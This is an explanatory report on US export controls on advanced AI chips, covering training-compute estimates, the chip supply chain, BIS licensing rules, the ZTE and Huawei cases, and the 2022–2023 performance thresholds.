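# US export controls on advanced chips and the supply of computing power for AI

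## How chips limit AI, and how US export law works

US export controls on advanced chips restrict who may buy the processors that train and run large AI systems, the memory inside those processors, and the machines that make both. China is the main target, but the rules also apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations group as D:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

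Before 2018, US policy let firms throughout the chip supply chain sell a wide range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The first Trump administration then restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, above all the telecommunications and chip firm Huawei. In October 2022, under President Biden, BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The second Trump administration has blacklisted more Chinese firms but approved some chips for sale.

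The stated aims of the controls are to keep the US lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress in both, especially for military use. Opponents argue that the controls weaken US firms and push China to build its own industry, when it might otherwise have come to depend on American suppliers. Supporters answer that US sales would fill gaps in what China can make for itself. The Congressional Research Service adds that self-reliance was already Chinese policy. Both sides assume that the supply of chips greatly affects what an AI developer can do.

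### Why large models need so many chips

Compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system, comes in units called FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the training total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, derives the 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then runs a correction backwards through the model, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds 4. Many recent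 models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these only the active parameters count.

A model with one trillion active parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of close to 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. No large training run keeps its chips at peak, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% of peak, one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Training the model in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s.

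The 40% figure is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%, but some runs fall above or below it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on a cluster of only 128 H100s, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for steady pretraining, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The example would take about 21,000 chips at 56% and about 55,000 at 21%. A developer with skilled engineers can therefore make up for much, but not all, of a chip shortage.

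The rule of thumb also leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers now use after the main training. The model writes many answers, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 operations per parameter for each token the model writes, instead of 6, because each token requires a forward pass to produce it, a second forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and then the full training computation. The chips also run less efficiently at this stage. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes they reach a clearly lower share of their peak speed than in ordinary training.

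A training run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer exceptional. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that size was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI projected from past trends that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. It estimates that the next version, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days on the assumptions above. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

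### What half the chips would mean

If the developer in the example could get only 14,500 H100s, the same run would take 200 days. That is feasible, and developers have lengthened their runs before. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a model that takes twice as long to train uses methods that are months older when it is finished, and its chips are unavailable for other work during the extra time. If the developer kept to 100 days, it would have half the compute. It could then shrink the model and the training text by about 30% each, to roughly 0.7 trillion parameters and 12 trillion tokens.

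The loss is heavier in research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only around $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. With half the budget and the same final runs, OpenAI would have had $2 billion for everything else instead of $4.5 billion, a cut of 56%. Final runs also took a minority of research compute spending at the two Chinese companies in the study, about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The shares of actual computing operations may differ from these shares of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more often during research.

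A company with too few chips cannot always make up for it by running experiments for longer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some new methods take few operations to develop but need many chips at once. For example, a better way to divide a job among thousands of chips is hard to test on a few hundred. Probably the best way around a shortage is to copy what has already worked elsewhere, which can save a company behind the leaders some experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this copying in their figures and found the evidence inconclusive, because MiniMax's numbers fit the idea but Z.ai's do not.

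Every answer from a chatbot or coding agent also uses chip time, often on the same chips that train new models. Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. If a company with that split lost half its chips, it could keep all of its research or keep serving all of its customers, but it would more likely ration both, with slower answers, tighter usage limits and fewer new models.

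### The parts of an AI chip and the firms that make them

An AI chip, as sold, is a package of several pieces of silicon. The central piece, the logic die, does the arithmetic. Nvidia's logic dies contain many identical processing blocks that work in parallel, each with units that multiply small grids of numbers in a single step (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Neural networks mostly multiply grids of numbers, which is why these chips are better than ordinary processors at AI. The die is limited in size because the equipment that prints circuits can expose only a certain area at a time. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, from 2024, gets round this limit by joining two dies so that they work as one.

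Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic die, where they hold the model's parameters and feed them to the die. The die's speed is wasted if data arrives late, and memory has been falling further behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.4 years, while the rate at which memory delivers data took more than three years to double. The third element is the packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses a method called CoWoS, which places the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

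Very few companies can make any of these things. Nvidia designs the leading chips and accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. All of these companies except Huawei rely on TSMC to manufacture their chips, and TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers depend on outside suppliers for their machinery. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of machines for the most advanced kind of lithography, the printing of circuits with light.

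The number of AI chips that can be made depends on whichever input is scarcest, and that changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, followed by memory from later in 2025 and probably through 2027. Over 2025, the four big US designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, which phones and personal computers also use. Memory has also become the most expensive component, making up 63% of an AI chip's component cost by the end of 2025, compared with 13% for the logic die. A government that wants to stop a rival from building AI chips can therefore do as much by withholding memory as by withholding the processor itself.

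This concentration makes the controls workable. A handful of firms account for nearly all of the supply, and all of them are in the United States or in places with close ties to it. No licensing office could keep track of chips made by hundreds of factories in dozens of countries. There are also few large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

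The US position has weaknesses. The United States had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their rules on chip-making machines closer to its own, and the Congressional Research Service notes that differences remain. China has chokepoints too, and has used export controls on gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets to put pressure on the United States in return. A country cut off from the main supply chain can also try to build a second one. Huawei's Ascend chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

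### How fast the supply is growing

Newer chips do several times the work of older ones, so computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than by number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

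The H100e unit measures speed on paper and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is serving users. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes these factors, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e figures are good for rough comparisons of size, but less good for judging a chip's value to a company that mostly serves customers.

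By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) worldwide, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because new chips take months to install. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was closer to sixfold a year. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

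This growth helps the controls work. An export ban leaves a country with the chips it already has, but if the world's stock triples in a year and that country adds nothing, its share falls by two thirds. Growth also works against the controls, because a small leak from a market this size can be large compared with what the buyer already owns.

### The legal tools

Congress gave BIS its current powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and for most of the years in between, presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually. The 2018 Act, which is permanent, covers "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses), whether they are physical goods, software or technical knowledge. It applies when an item leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another (a re-export),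 or changes hands within a foreign country.

An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character control number. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the last three digits identify the entry. Computers that contain such chips are listed under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, a score for speed, and its performance density, which is that score divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon.

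Whether a sale is legal depends on the item's control number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments before deciding. The regulations set a starting point for each kind of case. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse, and under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. A presumption of denial comes close to a ban, but officials can relax it without removing the item from the control list. For example, BIS approved Nvidia's H20 chip for China in August 2025 while still requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell it there.

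The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to sell them specified goods, including many that would not otherwise require one. Listing by name makes the controls precise but also limits their reach. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in September 2025 that a listing covered only the named parts and subsidiaries of a company, so unlisted firms could buy goods that a listed partner could not.

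Most advanced chips never cross the US border, so these controls would achieve little if they stopped there. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to items made abroad that pass two tests. First, the item must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Second, it must be going to a country or company that the rule targets. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines and design software, so the first test excludes very little and most of the argument is about the second. BIS aimed the rule at Huawei in 2020, extended it to advanced chips for China in 2022, and applied it to chip-making machines in 2024.

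BIS can also act fast. Most US agencies have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and then issue a final one, which often takes more than a year. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from that procedure. BIS usually issues an "interim final rule", which can take legal effect on the day of publication, and asks for comments afterwards. The October 2022 controls came out on 7 October and were fully in force two weeks later. BIS moves quickly because buyers stockpile if they get a warning. The Congressional Research Service observes that they often get one anyway, because BIS takes a long time to prepare new controls and sometimes lets certain sales continue for a while after the controls start.

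BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company or product by letter, without issuing a rule. In 2025 it told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement that July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to US firms.

### One chip, from California to Asia

An H100 that Nvidia sold in 2024 began as a design in Santa Clara, California. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The design process produces files that describe the chip's physical layout. When Nvidia sends these files to TSMC in Taiwan, it is exporting technology under US law, even though no object has left the country. The export is allowed because Taiwan is not an embargoed destination.

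TSMC makes the H100's logic die in Taiwan, using machines from ASML and American suppliers, and joins it to memory from South Korea. The finished chip has never been in the United States, but it is still the direct product of American technology. It is also fast enough to fall under export classification 3A090, so whether selling it requires a US license depends on the buyer.

In 2024, a cloud company in Singapore with no Chinese parent could buy the chip without a licence. A buyer in Shanghai needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial. The same applied to the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing, because since October 2023 the rules for these chips have covered the parent company's location as well as the delivery address.

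If the first buyer, the Singaporean cloud company, decides a year later to sell its H100s to a firm in Shanghai, it needs a licence from BIS. US law treats the sale as a re-export, even though both companies are foreign and the chips are shipped within Asia. Selling without a licence can bring a fine of twice the value of the deal or, for a deliberate violation, up to 20 years in prison. American courts may have trouble reaching a company in Singapore, but BIS can put it on the Entity List, which would cut it off from the American chips it needs to stay in business. Nvidia's liability depends largely on what it knew, or had reason to know, about where the chips would end up.

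The Singaporean company could also leave the chips in their racks and rent them to the Shanghai firm over the internet. Export law is built around the movement of goods, so it covers such a rental much less than it would a shipment.

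## Controls on named companies, 2015–2021

Before October 2022, the United States mostly controlled chip sales to China by restricting specific buyers. A Chinese company not on a US list could generally buy the same processors as an American one. The government used this method on Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, on the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei between 2018 and 2020, and on the chipmaker SMIC at the end of 2020.

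### Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers

In early 2015 the world's fastest known supercomputer was Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had built with 80,000 Intel processors. The Chinese government planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips, which would have raised its speed from 33 to over 110 petaflops (1 petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), according to Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*. Supercomputer rankings count 64-bit operations, which are much more demanding than the 16-bit operations used in AI training, so these speeds are not comparable with the H100's.

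In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply the chips to Inspur, its Chinese customer for the supercomputer projects. Intel applied and the department refused, the company confirmed to The Register (*US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*, 2015). In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. BIS explained in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that it believed the centres' Tianhe machines served nuclear weapons work. Suppliers now needed a licence to send the listed institutions any item subject to US export law, though BIS promised to judge applications case by case.

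The refusal stopped the Intel upgrade, but China kept its lead in the rankings. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed in China. The Register had predicted that the ban would push China to spend more on its own processors. TaihuLight is weak evidence for that, because such a machine takes years to develop and work on it must have started before the ban. The Register's article also cited Michael Hayden, a former head of the US National Security Agency, who had opposed older limits on computer exports because he thought the health of the US computer industry mattered more than a speed advantage over any one country. Opponents of the current controls make much the same argument.

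BIS kept adding supercomputing organisations to the Entity List. It added the supercomputer maker Sugon and four others in June 2019, and seven more in April 2021, this time with a presumption that licence applications would be denied.

### The ban on ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and lying to investigators. It also accepted a suspended "denial order", which BIS could activate if ZTE broke the agreement. A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry. It bars the company from taking part in any transaction covered by US export law, and bars everyone else from dealing with the company in such transactions.

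BIS activated the denial order against ZTE on 15 April 2018. ZTE had told the US government that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but it had paid them full bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). The ban was due to last almost seven years.

American firms supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Without those components, ZTE could finish and sell very little, even though it still had most of its parts. On 9 May, less than four weeks into the ban, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

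Four days later President Trump tweeted that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board and senior leadership. It also had to accept a compliance team that would answer to BIS for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July.

ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement* shows how sudden the damage was. Revenue fell from 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter to 11.9 billion in the second, then recovered to 26.7 billion by the fourth. Revenue for the whole year was down 21% from 2017, and ZTE lost 7 billion yuan after making a profit of 4.6 billion the year before. About half of the loss came from one-off items, of which the fine was probably the largest. ZTE also spent 16% less on research and development than in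 2017.

The Commerce Department had announced the ban as a regulatory matter unrelated to trade. But China made lifting it a key demand in the US-China trade dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). China's government therefore had reason to conclude that Washington could stop a large Chinese company within weeks and might bargain over doing so.

### Huawei and the factories in Taiwan

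The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2019) cites a US indictment that accused Huawei of supplying goods and banking services to Iran in breach of sanctions. Suppliers needed a licence to send the listed companies any item covered by US export law, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

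Most of Huawei's important chips were not subject to US export law, even though its subsidiary HiSilicon designed them with American software and TSMC made them in Taiwan with American machines. The law covered a foreign-made product only if it contained more than a set share of controlled US parts, or if it met the foreign direct product rule, which then applied to a narrow range of sensitive items. Huawei could therefore keep ordering from TSMC for a year after its listing.

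In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to close this gap. The new rule (Federal Register, 2020) covered chips designed by Huawei or a listed affiliate, if the factory's essential equipment was made using US technology. It applied when the seller knew the chips were going to one of those companies. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS widened the rule to cover those too.

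| What Huawei wanted to buy | Licence needed from May 2019? | From May 2020? | From August 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip made in the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Huawei design, made abroad with US tools | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Another firm's design, made abroad with US tools | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |

TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, in May 2020, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). BIS let foreign factories finish chips already in production on 15 May and ship them until 14 September. Huawei therefore had four months to receive a final stock of chips it had designed, but it could not add to that stock with new orders.

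The loss of its second-largest customer hardly hurt TSMC. In October 2020, the company forecast revenue growth of about 30% for the year in dollar terms (*Q3 2020 Earnings Call*, 2020). Other customers wanted the capacity, and TSMC's factories were busier than it had expected. TSMC also expected these customers to hold larger stocks of chips than usual for some time, partly because they worried about securing supply.

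The cut-off was much more serious for Huawei. In November 2020 it sold Honor, one of its two phone brands, to a consortium with Chinese government backing. Huawei reported revenue of 637 billion yuan for 2021, down 29% from 2020. Sales in its consumer business, mainly phones, fell by about half. The sale of Honor accounts for some of that fall, but Huawei sold it largely because it could no longer get the chips.

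US officials learned from this that control over foreign factories is stronger than control over American goods alone. A buyer that loses an American component can often find a Japanese, Korean or Taiwanese one, or design its own, but an advanced factory with no American machines is harder to find. The stronger control depends on the factory's cooperation, however. TSMC complied even though it lost a major customer by doing so, probably because it needed American equipment and had many American customers.

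### A limit on SMIC

Huawei could no longer use TSMC, and its best hope for a manufacturer in China was SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. BIS put SMIC and ten affiliates on the Entity List in December 2020, saying that China could use SMIC's technology to modernise its military.

SMIC's listing was narrower than Huawei's. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. BIS set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and would judge other items case by case. SMIC mostly made chips with older technology. A Commerce official quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2020) called the measure "a forward-looking technology redline" and said SMIC would certainly need a US tool to cross it. SMIC also had no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the most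 advanced lithography equipment, because the Dutch government had withheld an export licence in 2019.

The word "uniquely" left a large gap in the rule. Many machines for depositing and etching material work on both older and newer generations of chips, so they are not unique to either. The law firm Hughes Hubbard pointed out that the rule did not specify which items BIS meant. SMIC could keep applying for American equipment for its older production lines, and some of that equipment would also be useful for newer ones. BIS did not add China-wide controls on such dual-purpose tools until 2024.

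Despite the listing, SMIC's revenue rose by 39% in 2021, when a worldwide shortage made even older chips valuable. The listing was meant to hold back SMIC's technology, so revenue is a poor measure of whether it worked, but the growth shows that SMIC had plenty of money to invest.

### China's case for making its own chips

China's drive for self-reliance began before any of these bans. In 2014 its government issued a national semiconductor policy that aimed to build a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. According to the Congressional Research Service, China paired government financing with policies to attract foreign partners who could supply what it lacked. The plan assumed that Chinese companies would keep learning and buying from foreign ones for years.

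The bans made relying on American chips look dangerous. Until 2018, a Chinese equipment maker had good commercial reasons to choose an American chip over a worse Chinese one. After ZTE's shutdown, it also had to consider what would happen if the US government cut off the supply. Huawei had already replaced many American chips with its own designs, but it lost access even to the chips it had designed. The remaining gap was in manufacturing, which is far harder to fill than a gap in design.

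Officials in Washington noticed the change quickly. In May 2020 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained that Huawei had responded to its listing with "an indigenization effort", but said the effort still depended on US technology. Both points matter to the debate over whether controls backfire. The bans gave Chinese companies a stronger motive to buy at home, and state money was already available to build the industry. But China still lacked the necessary machines, and in 2020 no Chinese factory could make the chips Huawei had been buying from TSMC.

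China also tried to protect the imports it still needed. In 2020 its antitrust regulator set conditions requiring Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. The Congressional Research Service suggests these terms may help Chinese firms stockpile them before new controls take effect.

### Buying through companies that are not listed

A buyer can evade a control on named companies by using a name that is not on the list. BIS anticipated this in 2015, when it listed the supercomputing centres without warning, partly so that they could not set up aliases first. By June 2019 NUDT had used four aliases anyway, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, sold to NUDT between 2015 and 2021 despite the listing. In 2025 it pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million in penalties over the sales.

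BIS tried to list all of Huawei's affiliates. It added 46 in August 2019 and another 38 a year later, bringing the total to 152. By then Ross was accusing Huawei of working "through third parties" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, 2020). The August 2020 rules therefore required a licence whenever a listed company was the purchaser, intermediary or end user in a deal, even if another firm's name was on the order.

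A listed company could still free a business from the controls by selling it. BIS never listed Honor, which could work with American suppliers again after Huawei sold it, although Huawei had reportedly transferred some research teams and chip-design skills to it. Listed companies could also buy from suppliers that had their own equipment. In September 2025 BIS blacklisted several Chinese firms that it accused of passing controlled chip-making machines to SMIC.

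The most serious known case for AI became public in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip. TSMC had stopped shipping to the customer involved on 11 October. Taiwan's economy ministry said the customer had been buying from TSMC since before the 2020 deadline (Fortune, 2024). Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect. In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls, and warned that using them could also break US law.

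The foreign direct product rule applied to such a sale only if TSMC knew the chips were for Huawei. A manufacturer sees a design and a customer's name, and either can be misleading. Adding new companies to the list is also slow. Anyone can register a company in days, but before BIS can list it, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, has to find specific facts against it and vote. In September 2025, BIS tried to reduce this delay with a rule that covered companies at least half owned by listed ones. In 2022, it had already begun requiring a licence to sell the most advanced chips to any buyer in China, listed or not.

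## Performance limits and chips built to fit them, 2022–2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from restricting particular Chinese buyers to restricting a class of chip for all of China. Suppliers now needed a licence to send any chip above a certain performance to anyone there, and BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. Buyers in China could no longer avoid the controls by using aliases or unlisted affiliates. But chip designers could now design to a published limit, and by early November Nvidia was offering a chip that stayed within it.

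In late August, before it made the new controls public, BIS sent notices limiting exports by Nvidia and AMD, the two leading American designers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). BIS also kept its older method of restricting named organisations. It extended the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the supercomputing centres it had listed in 2015.

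### The case for covering all of China

BIS gave mostly military reasons for the rule. Its notice, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), says China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, and design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cites the surveillance of Chinese citizens and China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

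Those reasons could also have supported a longer Entity List. BIS went further because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and industry. If a civilian company may pass its chips or its results to the army, a seller cannot tell from the buyer's name how the chips will be used.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier. US policy had followed a "sliding scale" approach, which required staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that this approach no longer suited the times, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited that year's technology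 restrictions on Russia as evidence that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

These two aims lead to different rules. To deny China certain weapons uses, BIS would set the limit where those uses begin. To get the largest possible lead, as Sullivan wanted, it would keep the limit fixed as American chips improved, since raising it each year would bring back the sliding scale. BIS explained the rule in military terms, but a fixed limit fits Sullivan's aim at least as well.

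### The first test and the A100

The new entry in the control list, 3A090, set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both:

- a speed score of 4,800 or more, calculated as trillions of operations per second × the bit length of each operation
- a link to other chips that could carry 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together and leaving out traffic to ordinary memory

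The score includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can typically do about 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both speeds give a score of 4,800. The exporter had to use the format that gave the highest score, and the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some of the zeros in a grid of numbers, which doubles their advertised speed, but BIS required the speed without skipping.

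Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip from 2020 until the H100 arrived in 2022, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% over the performance limit, and its link runs at exactly 600 GB/s. BIS appears to have set both limits with the A100 in mind. The H100 scored more than three times the performance limit.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that train it must keep exchanging partial results, and a fast chip with a slow link spends much of its time waiting for data. BIS probably meant the condition on links to restrict chips that work well in large clusters without restricting those mostly used on their own.

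The limits also covered chips that Chinese companies designed and sent abroad for manufacture. BIS said that Chinese designs had been diverted to military use before. TSMC now needed a licence to fill an order from Shanghai for a chip above both limits, even if neither the designer nor the buyer was on any export-control list.

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia only had to get below one of them. It cut the A100's link from 600 to 400 GB/s, kept its arithmetic speed, and sold the result in China as the A800. It changed the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's servers, listed the H800 for China, Hong Kong and Macau, where the H100 was not on offer. The H800 plug-in card had a 400 GB/s link but the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds and memory bandwidth as the H100 card. A chip with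 a score of 12,104, two and a half times the limit, was therefore legal to sell to almost anyone in China.

Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers. The chip limit didn't require this, because even the fastest H100 scores only 4,288 in that format. Nvidia may have been responding to another part of the October 2022 rules, in which BIS required a licence for parts going into a Chinese "supercomputer". BIS defined this as a machine with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit speed, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit speed, in 41,600 cubic feet or less. About 2,000 H100 cards reach the 64-bit threshold. H800 cards reach the 32-bit threshold first, at about 3,900 cards. AI training hardly uses 64-bit arithmetic, so AI customers lost very little from the cut.

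The slower link reduced performance, but how much depends on the job, because engineers can have chips exchange one set of results while calculating the next, and can keep the heaviest traffic among a few neighbouring chips. The best evidence that the loss was small comes from the regulator, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which reported after a year of studying the controls that some chips they didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those they did.

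### The revision of October 2023

BIS released a new version of the rule on 17 October 2023, to take effect a month later. A companion rule tightened the limits on chip-making machines. Lenovo had stopped selling the H800 by the end of October.

The new rule has no link test. BIS muddied this point by telling one commenter, in the same document, that it was retaining the measure, but the new control text leaves it out, and the press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), confirms that BIS removed it. The limit of 4,800 stayed, and the score got a name and a more exact definition:

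total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations. The 2022 rule counted "operations", and exporters complained that the term had no agreed meaning. The rule also used the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and write the result in 32 bits, so an exporter could have read the old definition two ways and got two scores, one double the other. The new definition uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

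BIS also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres

The area used to calculate a chip's performance density includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional switches that manufacturers use in more advanced processes. Without this condition, a designer could have lowered the density by adding a large piece of cheap silicon made with an older process.

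The density limit was meant to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would have scored 2,496, far below 4,800, and a customer could have bought two and linked them together. But each half would have had the same density as the whole chip, about 6.0, and BIS now required a licence for any data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. A chip has a density of 5.92 if it scores 4,800 on 811 mm² of silicon, slightly less than the area of an A100. In effect, BIS held smaller chips to the density of a large chip at the old limit.

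BIS put somewhat weaker chips in a second tier. Exporters had to notify BIS before sending one to China, and BIS then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

| TPP of a data-centre chip | Performance density | Rule for sales to China from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 up to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
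| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days |
| 1,600 up to 2,400 | 3.2 up to 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days |
| Anything lower | – | No licence under this entry |

The rules were looser for gaming and other consumer chips, because the best of them now had scores in the same range as data-centre chips. Consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt, whatever their density, and those above it needed only a notification.

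### More countries and the headquarters test

The 2022 limit applied to China. BIS later read reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad, and it responded in two ways.

The October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries. It set a presumption of denial for Macau and the 22 arms-embargoed countries, which include China, and a presumption of approval for a further group, which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most sales to the second group could continue, but BIS would now see them in advance and could look for signs that the chips were going on to China.

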